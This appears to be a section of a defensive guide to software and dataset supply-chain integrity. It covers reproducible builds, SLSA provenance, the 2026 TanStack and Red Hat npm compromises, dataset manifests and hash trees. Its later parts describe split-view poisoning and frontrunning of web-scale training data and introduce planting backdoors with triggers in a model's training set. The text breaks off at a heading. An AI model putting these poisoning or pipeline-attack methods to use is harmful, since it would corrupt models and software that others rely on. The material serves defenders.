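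Container images are harder to compare, partly because a Dockerfile often installs whatever versions are newest on the day of the build. Solarin built each image twice on the same system, so an outsider working months later would probably get fewer matches. Even with fixed dates, 43% of the differing images Solarin inspected had different system logs, and 37% had different caches or small databases. Developers could delete most of these files at the end of the build.

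An image that doesn't match as a whole may still match in most of its layers. Solarin rebuilt the official image for the Go programming language and found that three of its five layers were identical to those on Docker Hub. These held more than 99% of the image's bytes, including the Go tools. The other two layers differed in size by 9 bytes and 2 bytes, which Solarin attributes to dates and similar details. An investigator would still have to open them, because the larger one, at about 291 kilobytes, is big enough to hold malware.

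*Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (2026) also considers a weaker standard, in which a rebuilt image has the same software components in the same versions as the original. This standard is useful for repeating an experiment but gives little protection against an attacker, who can alter a component's files without changing its version number.

Artifacts can also become impossible to rebuild over time. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) re-examined 18,904 Android app versions that had once been reproducible and found that 83.7% could still be built at all. It is therefore best to rebuild an artifact soon after its release and keep the result.

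Few users will do this themselves, so it helps if someone does it once for everybody. Google's *OSS Rebuild* rebuilds the most popular packages on PyPI, npm and Crates.io, the Rust registry. Google, quoted in *Introducing OSS Rebuild* (Willison, 2025), explains that the service removes differences such as file compression before comparing its own build with the published package. If the two match, it publishes a record of how it built the package. This record gives users independent support for the published file. A missing record means little, because many legitimate packages fail to rebuild.

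### What a rebuild still takes on trust

Rebuilding a package also reproduces any malicious code in its source. Debian built its infected package from xz's own release, so anyone who repeated the build from that release would have produced the same backdoor. Customers can't rebuild some code because its source isn't public. For example, NVIDIA's base images include GPU libraries that the company distributes only in compiled form. Customers can still compare these libraries with NVIDIA's digests.

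The result also depends on the compiler. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described a compiler that recognises the source code of the login program and inserts a backdoor while compiling it. The compiler also recognises its own source code and adds both behaviours to any new compiler built from it. The attacker can then remove the malicious code from the compiler's source. Anyone who compiles the clean source with the infected compiler gets another infected compiler, and outsiders who rebuild other programs with it will reproduce the same backdoors and see a match.

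In 2005 David A. Wheeler published a way to detect this, called *diverse double-compiling*. It tests a suspect compiler, A, using A's source code, S, and a second compiler, T, with a different origin. The tester first compiles S with T to get a new compiler, B. B's bytes differ from A's because T generates different instructions, but B should behave as S specifies. The tester then compiles S with B to get C.

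If A hasn't been tampered with and came from compiling S with itself, then A and C are both translations of S by compilers that behave identically. With reproducible builds, they should match byte for byte. If they don't, either the builds weren't reproducible or A contains something that isn't in its source. A match shows that A corresponds to its source, unless T carries a trick that also works on S. Wheeler's method doesn't require T to be free of faults, as long as it translates S correctly. Repeating the test with a third compiler from yet another origin makes a shared trick even less likely.

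## Checking where and how a package was built

Few users can rebuild the packages they install, and many uncompromised packages wouldn't match the published version if rebuilt. Users can more quickly check build provenance, the signed record of which pipeline built an artifact and from which source. But on 11 May 2026 an attacker published malicious versions of TanStack's JavaScript packages with valid provenance, and three weeks later someone did the same with 32 packages from Red Hat. The attacks exploited different weaknesses, so a fix for one may not prevent the other.

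### Making and checking the record

GitHub runs a build service called GitHub Actions. Projects control it through *workflows*, files in the repository that list the steps to run and the events that start them. A typical release workflow starts when someone adds a change to the main *branch*, the line of development the project publishes from.

GitHub gives the running workflow an identity token that specifies the repository, workflow and branch. The workflow sends this token to Sigstore, the signing service whose public log helped confirm the safe Trivy image. Sigstore checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that ties a signing key to that identity. The workflow signs the provenance record with this key, so the project doesn't have to protect a permanent one.

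The user's software first checks the record's signature and whether the digest in the record matches the downloaded file. It then compares the builder, repository and workflow with the expected values. SLSA allows a project to state these values in the registry. If the project doesn't, a user can take them from the first release they see and check later releases for changes. Accepting any valid record is much weaker, because an attacker can get one for a malicious package by building it from their own repository.

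SLSA allows the build steps to supply the artifact's digest, even at its highest build level. The added risk is limited, because anyone who controls the steps can usually make the build produce any file they like. As a result, provenance is better evidence of which workflow ran than of whether the project meant to release the artifact.

### The build levels

SLSA's *Build* sets out three levels above level 0, which has no requirements.

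| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the package was built, which may be unsigned | Against mistakes, such as building from a change that isn't in the public repository |
| 2 | A hosted service runs the build, then generates and signs the record | Against tampering after the build |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds and keeps signing secrets away from the build steps | Against tampering during the build |

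At SLSA level 2, forging a build record requires a deliberate attack, though according to SLSA the attack "may be easy to perform". Level 2 mainly deters people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired. Level 3 is meant to make forgery too difficult for most attackers.

The difference is that level 3 requires builds to be isolated. A build must not be able to read the build service's secrets, including the key that signs provenance. Builds that run at the same time must not affect each other, and each must start in a fresh environment. A build must also be unable to put false entries in a *cache* used by another build. A cache stores files, such as downloaded dependencies, for later builds to reuse. SLSA requires a build's output to be the same whether or not it uses one.

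These rules apply even between two builds of the same project. That matters because a project may test a stranger's code in one build and publish its own in the next.

According to SLSA, users at level 2 still have to trust every developer who can influence the pipeline, while at level 3 they trust the build service instead. On GitHub, a project currently reaches level 3 by calling a shared workflow rather than writing its own, so its users also have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

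### The TanStack compromise

TanStack had a workflow that measured how much a proposed change would increase the size of its packages. It ran on pull requests from anyone, including those made from a *fork*, a contributor's own copy of the repository.

GitHub normally makes a newcomer's pull request wait for approval before it runs workflows. TanStack's workflow used the pull_request_target trigger, which runs a workflow without waiting for approval and in the project's own security context. The trigger is suitable for jobs that don't run the contributor's code, such as adding labels, but TanStack's workflow ran that code by building it. The danger was well known, and *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* attributes five compromises to this trigger and a similar one, which together tie for the most common root cause.

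Whoever wrote the workflow had seen part of the risk and given the job read-only permissions, but these didn't cover the cache, which the job shared with the release workflow. Maintainer Tanner Linsley's account, reposted as traeai's *Postmortem*, describes what followed almost minute by minute.

The attacker's code ran in the size-measuring job at 11:11 UTC on 11 May. At 11:29 the job saved a 1.1 GB dependency cache, which now included the attacker's files, under the label that the release workflow would look up. Two minutes later the attacker replaced the pull request's contents with a copy of the main branch, so it showed no changes, and closed it. Deleting the pull request's branch didn't remove the cache.

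Nearly eight hours later, at 19:15, a maintainer merged an unrelated, genuine fix. This started the release workflow, which restored the poisoned cache and ran the attacker's code. The workflow had permission to request an identity token because it needed one to publish to npm. The attacker's code took the token from the memory of the program running the job and used it to publish directly to npm.

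The workflow's tests failed, so it skipped its own publishing step, but the malicious packages were already being uploaded to npm. A second merge, a minute after the first, had started another run with the same cache. Between 19:20 and 19:26, the two runs published 84 malicious versions, two for each of 42 packages. The attacker had not stolen a permanent npm password, and OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) notes that the attacker had not modified the publishing workflow either.

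The attack depended on all three weaknesses. Without the unsafe trigger, the stranger's code would have waited for approval. Without the shared cache, it would have stayed in a job that couldn't publish. If the code in the release job hadn't been able to get the token, it would have needed another way to publish under TanStack's name.

An outside researcher posted a full analysis at about 19:50. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and learned of the attack from outsiders. It couldn't withdraw most of the malicious versions, because npm stops maintainers from removing packages that others depend on. From about 21:00 it marked those versions with warnings while it waited for npm to remove their files. Linsley thinks the failed tests were lucky, because an attacker who hadn't broken them might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

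TanStack has since removed the trigger, switched off the caches and pinned the ready-made steps it uses to full fingerprints, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*. On 26 June, GitHub made the main branch's cache read-only for jobs started by pull_request_target and other low-trust events, according to trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* (2026). This closes the route used at TanStack. But a job started by an ordinary change to the main branch can still write to the cache, and that job may itself have taken in something malicious. GitHub's standard step for fetching source code now also refuses code from forks in the riskiest kinds of job unless the project overrides it.

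### From TanStack to AI companies

The malicious packages stole credentials from the machines that installed them. Like the earlier worms, they looked for other packages the victim could publish.

Malicious versions of Mistral AI's JavaScript packages were on npm by 22:45 UTC that evening and stayed there for about three hours, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-44735 · Npm · @Mistralai/Mistralai+2* (2026). Mistral (2026) traced them to an affected developer's device and found no impact on its infrastructure. The malicious code in the npm versions couldn't run because it referred to a file that didn't exist, but the Python package, mistralai 2.4.6, collected credentials on Linux machines whenever a program loaded it.

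Checking where Mistral's Python package came from could have exposed the compromise. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) reports that Mistral's repository contained no tag, source change or release run for version 2.4.6, and that the upload bypassed the company's usual pipeline.

Guardrails AI makes a Python framework that checks the output of language models. A malicious version, 0.10.1, appeared on PyPI at about 01:00 UTC on 12 May. According to the company's advisory, summarised in Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*, someone stole an employee's GitHub token and used it to start workflows in several repositories. These workflows exposed the secrets used to publish the package. The attacker's only change to the package was to add about fifteen lines to one file. Those lines worked much like the ones in Mistral's package and fetched a program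 with the same name, so the same people were probably behind both.

Researchers found the malicious version within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project. Guardrails AI then cancelled all the API keys for its hosted services, according to OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026). The company saw no requests to its own servers from the malicious version, but this doesn't show that people who installed it were safe, because malware can steal their cloud keys without contacting those servers.

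OpenAI used the packages, and its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware reached two employees' devices and took a limited set of credentials from internal source code repositories. Those repositories also held the signing certificates that computers and phones use to recognise OpenAI's apps. The company found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates, but replaced them as a precaution and asked Mac users to update their apps by 12 June.

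OpenAI checked its published software for unauthorised changes. It also reviewed every app that had been submitted under the old certificates to Apple for *notarization*, Apple's check of Mac software, and found nothing unexpected. The second review is useful because a thief who signed a fake app outside OpenAI's release pipeline would leave no trace there, but would still need Apple to notarize the app to get it past a Mac's default protections.

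OpenAI had already begun to introduce a waiting period for new packages, along with software that validates their provenance. It believes the new settings would have prevented the download, but the two devices didn't have them yet. The waiting period probably would have worked, but a provenance check that looked only for the right repository and workflow would have accepted the malicious TanStack packages.

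### The argument over level 3

Several reports said the TanStack packages carried "valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations". An *attestation* is a signed record, such as build provenance. If the reports were right, SLSA's highest build level would have failed against an attack it was designed to stop.

The SLSA project replied that the signatures were valid but the level 3 label was wrong. npm's built-in provenance meets level 2, which doesn't require builds to be isolated. The attack broke three level 3 rules, because one run poisoned another's cache, the attacker's code persisted into the later run, and that code could reach the identity used for signing.

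The SLSA project has an interest in defending its levels, but the specification supports that defense. It explicitly forbids cache poisoning and requires that build steps have no access to the secrets used to authenticate provenance. The provenance records accurately showed that TanStack's release workflow had run on GitHub's machines from the main branch of the right repository, but an attacker's code was running inside that workflow.

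A valid signature doesn't establish a package's SLSA level. Under SLSA's model, someone has to assess the build service separately, and in one of its examples the service certifies itself. A team that wants level 3 packages therefore needs its own list of the builders it accepts at that level. Listing "GitHub" would be too broad, because GitHub can run both a project's own workflow at level 2 and a suitable shared workflow at level 3.

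SLSA level 3 would have blocked the poisoned cache at TanStack, but the levels don't cover whether a project uses a safe trigger. The stranger's code would still have run with the project's rights in the size-measuring job, where it could have stolen any other secrets within reach.

### The Red Hat packages

An attacker compromised Red Hat's npm packages without needing a flaw in the isolation between builds. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) dates the start of the attack to 29 May, when the attacker used a GitHub account compromised through a malicious extension for the VS Code editor. The attacker put malicious code into the company's repositories and altered configuration files to infect other developers who opened the folders.

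BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains how this led to published packages on 1 June. The compromised account added a fake release workflow to short-lived branches. GitHub ran the workflow and gave it identity tokens, which npm accepted. The rules protecting the main branch didn't stop the attacker, who never changed that branch.

npm accepted the tokens because it ties the right to publish to a repository and the filename of a workflow, but not to a branch, as SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* (2026) points out. Anyone who could create a branch could therefore put a different workflow under the approved filename and publish with it.

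The packages appeared in two bursts, one lasting 33 seconds and the other about three minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave*. SafeDep counted 64 malicious versions that day, and a day later Microsoft (2026) counted more than 90. Both reported 32 packages, as did Red Hat's final bulletin.

According to BoostSecurity's analysis, the attacker's steps existed only on the temporary branches, so a reviewer who read the main branch would have seen ordinary Red Hat code that didn't match the published packages. This explains two descriptions of the source that seem to conflict. SANS Internet Storm Center says the pipeline ran genuine Red Hat code with steps the attacker had added, while Wiz's *Miasma* (2026) found that the releases didn't match their source repositories.

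The attack had little effect on Red Hat's customers. The packages were parts of the web interface for one of its services, and the company released no new version of that interface during the attack. It also found none of the malicious versions in its products. But other people did download the packages, which together get about 80,000 downloads in an average week, according to Wiz.

Checking the branch might also have helped users catch the Red Hat attack. The TanStack records listed the usual branch, main. If the Red Hat records were equally complete, they would have listed the attacker's temporary branches, and a user who accepted only packages built from main would have rejected the Red Hat packages but accepted the TanStack ones.

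### Testing the remedies

SLSA's authors and others have suggested several further protections. The two attacks make a useful test of them.

| Protection | TanStack | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated builder | Blocks the poisoned cache | Doesn't help, because the attacker wrote the workflow |
| Evidence of source review | Doesn't help, because the source was genuine | Rejects changes from unreviewed branches |
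| Alert on releases from failed runs | Exposes the attack within seconds | Works only if the attacker's run fails |
| Independent rebuild | Produces a different package | Produces a different package if built from main |
| Human approval of each release | Holds the packages back | Holds the packages back |

An isolated builder protects a build from outside interference, but it will still carry out build instructions written by an attacker. The SLSA specification limits level 3 to ensuring that "a well-intentioned build runs securely". SLSA is also developing a separate set of levels for the build machine, with signed evidence of the system image it started from. Nothing suggests that either attacker tampered with GitHub's system images, so that evidence would probably have looked normal in both cases.

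Source review addresses the weakness that Red Hat's attacker exploited. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels of it. Level 1 requires version control, and level 2 adds a preserved history with signed evidence of who made each change. At level 3, the hosting service enforces the project's rules on chosen branches. At level 4, two trusted people must agree to every change on a protected branch.

The service that hosts the source may be unable to provide any evidence about a change on an unprotected branch. A user who required level 4 evidence would therefore have received none for the Red Hat packages and rejected them. Copying reviewed code to another branch wouldn't have helped the attacker, because the reviewers' approval applies only to the branch they gave it for. SLSA also requires a project that suspends a rule to start a new period of continuous enforcement, so the gap should appear in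 the evidence.

This evidence would not have helped at TanStack, because the malicious files were in the cache and the release came from genuine source code. Two-person review also does not stop an attacker who controls two trusted accounts or exploits a *trusted robot*, an automated account that a project can exempt from review.

Alerts on failed runs take little effort to set up and would have worked well at TanStack. The first batch of packages began appearing at 19:20:39, and the run that published them failed eight seconds later. The second batch, which contained half of the malicious versions, began at 19:26:14. An automatic rule that suspended publishing after such a failure would have had nearly five and a half minutes to stop it.

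Alerting a person would have helped less. SLSA says an alert could have shortened the exposure window "by hours", but an outsider reported the attack only about half an hour after it began. Most of the delay after that occurred because TanStack could not remove the files. An alert would help more in a quieter attack that no outsider noticed.

At Red Hat the attacker wrote the workflow, so whether the run failed depended on the attacker's competence. A rule that flagged releases from a new branch would have been more useful there. Linsley suggests another rule that flags releases from an unexpected step in the workflow. It would have caught the TanStack releases even if the tests had passed.

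An independent rebuilder would have had neither TanStack's poisoned cache nor its stolen token. For Red Hat's packages, the result would have depended on which source the rebuilder used. A build from the main branch would have differed from the published package. But a rebuilder who used the source listed in the provenance and followed the workflow there might have reproduced the malware and reported a match. A rebuild also takes time, so users need to wait for the result before installing the package.

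Human approval might have helped most, although it takes work at every release. Since May 2026, npm has offered *staged publishing*, in which new versions wait until a maintainer approves them with a second login factor. GitHub, which runs npm, says this separates the pipeline's credentials from the right to release. TanStack's maintainers would have seen 42 packages awaiting approval from a failed workflow that should not have submitted any. Red Hat's attacker would have needed an npm login and its second factor in addition to the GitHub account. Staged publishing is optional, and it does not help if maintainers approve releases without checking them.

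Users can also reduce the damage on their own machines. Both attacks ran code during installation. By default, npm version 12 disables installation scripts and dependencies fetched directly from source repositories, which the TanStack malware used. These defaults wouldn't have stopped the Mistral or Guardrails AI malware on PyPI, because that malware ran when a program loaded the package.

### What provenance still prevents

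Provenance remains useful against attackers who can't get into the project's pipeline. In a *dependency confusion* attack, someone publishes a package under a name that a company uses internally, hoping that the company's installer will fetch the public one by mistake. The attacker can give the fake package a convincing description and a high version number, but can't obtain provenance from the company's repository. According to SLSA, level 2 is effective against this attack. The user's software has to require provenance from the right repository, since the fake package may have valid provenance from another one.

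The same check catches files that an attacker uploads directly to a registry, such as Mistral's Python package, as long as the user's software treats missing provenance as an error. If the software only shows a badge when provenance is present, the user has to notice that the badge has gone.

Provenance also helps investigators after a successful attack. At TanStack, it let them trace the malicious versions to two workflow runs, and from there to the cache. SafeDep found the cause of the Red Hat attack in the provenance. Without these records, the investigators would have had to consider every maintainer's laptop and npm password as a possible source.

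Most teams can't check all this evidence for thousands of dependencies. SLSA proposes a *verification summary*, a signed statement from a trusted verifier that has checked the provenance, the source review and any other evidence a policy requires. The user's software then checks one statement for each package. The team still has to know what the verifier's policy covers, because a verifier that checked only the repository and workflow would have approved the TanStack and Red Hat packages.

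## Checking that a dataset is the one that was approved

Suppose the team from the earlier example has reviewed its question-and-answer dataset and approved it for training. When training starts three weeks later, the team needs to know that the training machine is reading the same data. A dataset is a set of files, so the team can check it much as it checks a package. (Whether the approved examples would teach a model something harmful is a separate question.)

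### Revisions, digests and signed lists

On Hugging Face, requesting a dataset by name returns the latest version the uploader published. Each saved version, called a *revision*, has a fingerprint that the uploader can't reassign. If the team requests the dataset by the fingerprint of the revision it reviewed, it gets that revision, or an error if the uploader has deleted it.

Copies of the data may also sit in cloud folders and on training machines, where no hub tracks revisions. The team can keep a signed manifest for these copies that lists every file with its digest. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which one signature covers the whole list. The signature is a separate file, so signing leaves the data unchanged. The checking program should also reject any file that isn't on the list, since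 an attacker could otherwise add files.

The manifest should record what each file is for. *LoCaR* (2026), a study of image retrieval, describes what can happen without this record. Its software requested the training split from a public copy of a dataset, but the copy contained only validation and test files. The loading code returned those files without an error, and the declared split and size looked plausible. An audit flagged 16.93% of the evaluation examples as probably present in the supposed training data. Every file could have matched its digest, but a manifest that named the training files would have exposed the mistake.

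### One file among 1,048,576

A digest is 32 bytes, so a list of digests for 1,048,576 files is about 34 megabytes. Someone who wants to check one file needs the whole list, because the signature covers all of it. A *hash tree*, which also protects public signing logs, greatly reduces the amount of data needed for this check.

As in those logs, a program combines the files' digests in pairs until only one is left. Each round halves the number of digests, so 1,048,576 (2^20) files take 20 rounds. The team signs the last digest, called the *root*.

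To prove that file 6 belongs to the dataset, someone supplies the file and 20 *sibling* digests, one for each round:

1. The checker computes the digest of file 6 and joins it with the digest of file 5. Hashing the two together gives the digest for files 5 and 6.
2. Joining that with the digest for files 7 and 8 gives the digest for files 5 to 8.
3. Joining that with the digest for files 1 to 4 gives the digest for files 1 to 8.
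4. The checker continues in this way until the 20th sibling, which covers the entire second half of the dataset. The result must equal the signed root.

The 20 siblings take up 640 bytes, and doubling the dataset adds one more sibling. A program can also find a single altered file in 20 steps by comparing two trees from the root down and following the branch that differs.

A hash tree can reveal changes only to the data covered by its leaves, the digests at the bottom of the tree. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes a tree for sound recordings in which each leaf covers a recording, its label and the features computed from it. Flipping one label then changes the root, and the training program stops before it loads any data. If the leaves covered only the recordings, flipping a label would not change the root. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity*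 (2026) gives each column of a table its own branch, so a mismatch also shows which column changed.

A hash tree also allows deletions. If a person withdraws consent, the team can delete that person's file and keep its digest, and the proofs for all other files still work. But someone could recover a short text, such as a phone number, from the digest by hashing every possible number until one matched. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes adding a random value before hashing, which prevents this as long as the value stays secret.

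A proof for one file doesn't show that the training machine holds no extra files, so the team still has to recompute the whole tree before training. It also has to store the root safely. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees* warns that the administrator of a central digest registry could silently rewrite old entries, which is a reason to publish the root in a public log.

### Datasets that keep growing

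These checks assume that the dataset is finished. Croissant, a widely used format for describing datasets, has special rules for datasets that are still being updated. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) gives the example of stock prices stored in one file per year. In 2023, the files for 2000 to 2022 should have digests, but the 2023 file changes daily and should have none until the year ends. The newest data therefore can't be checked against a digest for up to a year. If the publisher instead writes a new file each day and never changes it, every file can have a digest from the start.

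A version number isn't enough to confirm that a dataset is the one that was approved. MLCommons advises against raising the number when the only change is newer data, so two teams can both have version 2.1 and train on different records.

### Datasets that are lists of web addresses

Many large image datasets are published as lists of image addresses and captions, without the images. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) describes how curators take the addresses and captions from web archives, download the images to filter them, and then publish only the filtered list. Publishing the images would be expensive and could cause privacy and copyright problems. Users download the images again, perhaps years later, from whoever controls the addresses by then.

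*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how an attacker could make a dataset's curator and its user see different content at the same web address, an attack it calls *split-view poisoning*. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, because domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and anyone can then buy them.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports a search for expired domains in ten datasets, with those for sale ranked by the number of images per dollar. For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. The same amount would have been enough to control 0.01% of COYO-700M. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day of its release because some domains had expired during the nearly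 one year it took to collect.

The researchers also bought some of these domains to see whether anyone still downloaded the datasets. Their server logged every request and returned an error. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

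They found no evidence of a real attack. They had the original images for Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), and only one of the dataset's larger domains had changed both owner and images. The new owner was showing advertisements.

Carlini and colleagues also described *frontrunning*, in which an attacker edits a publicly editable page just before it is copied into a snapshot. Wikipedia took its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied the articles in numerical order, so an attacker could predict, to within about half an hour, when most articles would be copied. Even if editors undid the change minutes later, the snapshot would keep it. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that bans and limits on editing would lower the figure.

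Digests protect against split-view poisoning but not against frontrunning, because a malicious edit is already in the snapshot when the curator computes the digest. To counter frontrunning, Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect about 90% of them, given that editors needed 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. Or it could hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in that time.

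### What has changed since 2023

Six of the datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, now come with SHA-256 digests of their images. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to img2dataset that protects anyone who uses it by checking downloaded images against these digests. About three-quarters of the requests to their domains came from this program.

Published digests help only if users check them. Two older face datasets already had digests, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. LAION had also published digests for its largest collection, but these covered only the text of each image's address and caption, so a swapped image would have passed the check. Three datasets that appeared after the researchers first released their paper had no digests.

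The researchers notified Wikipedia about the frontrunning weakness, and researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged it. More than two years later, in May 2025, guidance from the NSA and partner agencies still described the snapshots as being taken at known times.

Such lists decay quickly. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports a more recent crawl of DataComp, another list of image addresses. By 3 April 2026 the crawl had tried 371.8 million addresses, and 76.1% returned a file. Only about 40% gave a usable image, mainly because the crawl rejected small images. These figures don't measure how many files were still the originals, so they can't be used to estimate how much of DataComp an attacker might have replaced.

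Some projects deal with dead links by substituting other images. *Theia* (2026) rebuilt part of a dataset of disaster photographs, and its downloader ran until it had exactly 100,000 intact images. Another team running the same program a year later would also get 100,000 images, but probably not the same ones. The downloader checks that each file arrived complete, which doesn't show that it is the file the curator saw.

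Hosting the images avoids the problem. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does this with public-domain images, which it can store without the usual copyright obstacles. It still occasionally replaces an image with a similar one, so users need to know which revision they have.

### What exact matching costs

Websites often re-encode or resize images to save space. A visitor may see no difference, but a strict check discards the image because its digest no longer matches.

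Carlini and colleagues measured the loss by comparing the CC3M images from 2018 with a new download in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original digests. A strict check would have discarded 1.8 million available images and kept only a third of the original dataset. Most of these changes were probably harmless, since the search for attacks on the same dataset had found almost nothing suspicious.

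The remaining images may not be representative either. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) found that images in a DataComp collection that no longer downloaded were on average slightly larger and contained more faces than those that still did. The study didn't examine images that a digest check would reject, but these could differ from the rest in similar ways.

A *perceptual hash* stays the same when an image changes only slightly. COYO-700M includes these hashes, which are useful for finding accidental damage, but an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its hash matches the original's.

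A better compromise might be to accept exact matches and check who owns the domains behind the rest. Carlini and colleagues searched for attacks by finding domains where both the images and the owner had changed. A team could discard only the images from such domains, which would probably save most of the 1.8 million. This rule would miss an attacker who hacked a website without buying its domain.

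Whatever the team accepts, it should download the images once, record their digests and train from that copy. This ensures that the team trains on the same images it reviewed, but doesn't prove that they are the ones the curator saw.

### Following one record through processing

Checking that a dataset downloaded correctly is only the first step, because training data, such as a photo of a red bicycle with the caption "bike for sale", usually goes through several rounds of changes afterward.

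Records made when a dataset is collected can be very good evidence for this check. *Nucleus-Image* (2026), which presents an image-generating model, gives each picture a key based on its contents and records its web address and digest. It leaves the picture file unchanged and puts later additions, such as quality scores and new captions, in a separate table. If results suddenly change, the developers can trace the cause to a particular step.

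Cleaning a dataset makes its files harder to trace to their originals. If the team crops the bicycle photo, the new file has a new digest, and only a written record connects it with the original. The NSA guidance therefore recommends storing each lasting change as a new entry with a description. Removals also need a record. *MONET* (2026), an open image dataset, dropped 225,389 images because their addresses pointed to Shutterstock, a seller of stock photos. To distinguish such a removal from one by a dishonest employee, an outsider needs the original pool and the exact rule, so that they can rerun the filter and compare digests.

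The team next removes repeated items, a step called *deduplication*. If the bicycle photo appeared on two websites, the team keeps one copy and may lose the record of the other address. It may also miss duplicates if it compares only the original files. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examined datasets that turn programs into pictures for training malware detectors. In one dataset, every program file had a different digest, but 15.6% of the pictures were duplicates because some programs differed only in parts that the conversion ignored. A digest of the original file "does not identify the model's input", so the team should also compute digests of the data in the form the model will read.

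An outsider usually can't check every step in a dataset's history if a model rewrote some of the records. Many datasets, including MONET, contain fuller captions written by AI models, so "bike for sale" might become "a red bicycle leaning against a brick wall". A filter gives the same result every time, but a model often chooses its words partly at random, and the provider of a hosted model may replace it without notice. The team can record the model, the prompt and a digest of the new caption. The digest shows that nobody has changed the caption since, but rerunning the model usually won't reproduce the caption and so can't confirm that the model wrote it.

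*Poisoned Acoustics* suggests that each stage sign its output before the next stage uses it. This would expose tampering between stages, but a compromised stage can still sign bad output, just as TanStack's pipeline signed malicious packages.

The last step is to check that the finished model was trained on the approved dataset. *Training Witnesses* (2026) presents a method for proving that a training run used certain data and did not use other data, by checking random samples of the work. Some earlier methods prove the whole computation, but they work only for tiny models. These methods are still at the research stage, so a buyer has to trust the developer's records of what went into training.

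### Standards for recording lineage

A dataset's *lineage* is the record of where its contents came from and what people or programs did to them. Several standards now cover lineage, but they differ in what they record and how widely people use them.

| Standard | What it can record about a dataset | Use |
|---|---|---|
| SPDX 3.0 | Name, version, sources, licence, integrity | Published, with the dataset part optional |
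| CycloneDX | Contents, owners, digests, earlier versions | Published, with dataset entries optional |
| Croissant 1.1 | Digest of each file, sources, processing steps | Format in wide use, with digests and lineage optional |
| OpenSSF Model Signing | Signed list of files and digests | In use for models, possible for datasets |

SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for listing everything in a product. They began with software and later added datasets. SPDX (2024) includes provenance and integrity in its scope, but its draft rules for version 3.0 make only the core and software parts mandatory, so a supplier can comply without describing any dataset. Version 3.1, which updates the dataset part and adds provenance information, was still a release candidate in February 2026 (Bennet, 2026, *What's new in SPDX 3.1*).

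Croissant is the most widely used of these formats for datasets. MLCommons (2026) counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant descriptions, and hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle include them on their pages. These descriptions may not document a dataset's lineage, because version 1.1 added detailed provenance only in January 2026 and publishers can leave it out. Common Crawl, which publishes large archives of the web, has adopted the new version.

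Croissant's lineage entries are statements by the publisher. One example in the specification describes an altered version of the image collection ImageNet. It lists ImageNet as the source but gives no digest for it, so a reader can't tell which copy the publisher started from. Several digests elsewhere in the specification are too short for SHA-256, and one is just the word "sha256", so these would fail a check.

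OpenSSF Model Signing provides the missing signature, but so far mainly for models. *Model Signature Verification* says NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC catalogue this way, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle has also integrated the format. The format can include datasets, but Google (2025) described extending signing to them as a future goal. Fields for a model's training data sources were also still planned in June 2025. A team that doesn't want to wait can put a Croissant description containing a digest for each source in the same folder as the data, then sign the whole folder so that the signature covers the lineage as well as the files.

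The NSA guidance, which agencies from the UK, Australia and New Zealand co-wrote, recommends much the same evidence. Whoever revises a dataset should sign the revision, and the record of changes should only allow additions. Curators should publish digests of their data, periodically re-download it and investigate any change. The training program should check the database's certificate at each run and stop if the check fails. The guidance contains no figures on how many organisations follow it.

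The agencies also recommend *content credentials* for photos and other media. These are signed details about who made a file and how it was edited. They help establish where a picture came from but, according to the guidance, don't show whether it is true.

The agencies concede that raw web crawls have no original, curated version to take a digest from. They suggest relying on agreement between sources, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites, but the rule would also discard most pictures that appear only once. The agencies advise organisations that can't check such data properly not to use it for now.

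## Checking what a dataset will teach a model

The team's question-and-answer dataset may contain poisoned examples even if it has passed every check so far. Some might promote a fraudulent website after an odd phrase, for instance. If a model learns this hidden behaviour in training, the behaviour is called a *backdoor*, and the phrase that sets it off is its *trigger*.

Unlike a program, a dataset has no source code to check it against. If 300 of 40,000 answers recommend the same website, the site may be popular or someone may have planted the answers, and no reference copy shows how many to expect. A reviewer has to judge the examples directly, or train a model on them and examine the result.

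### How few documents are enough

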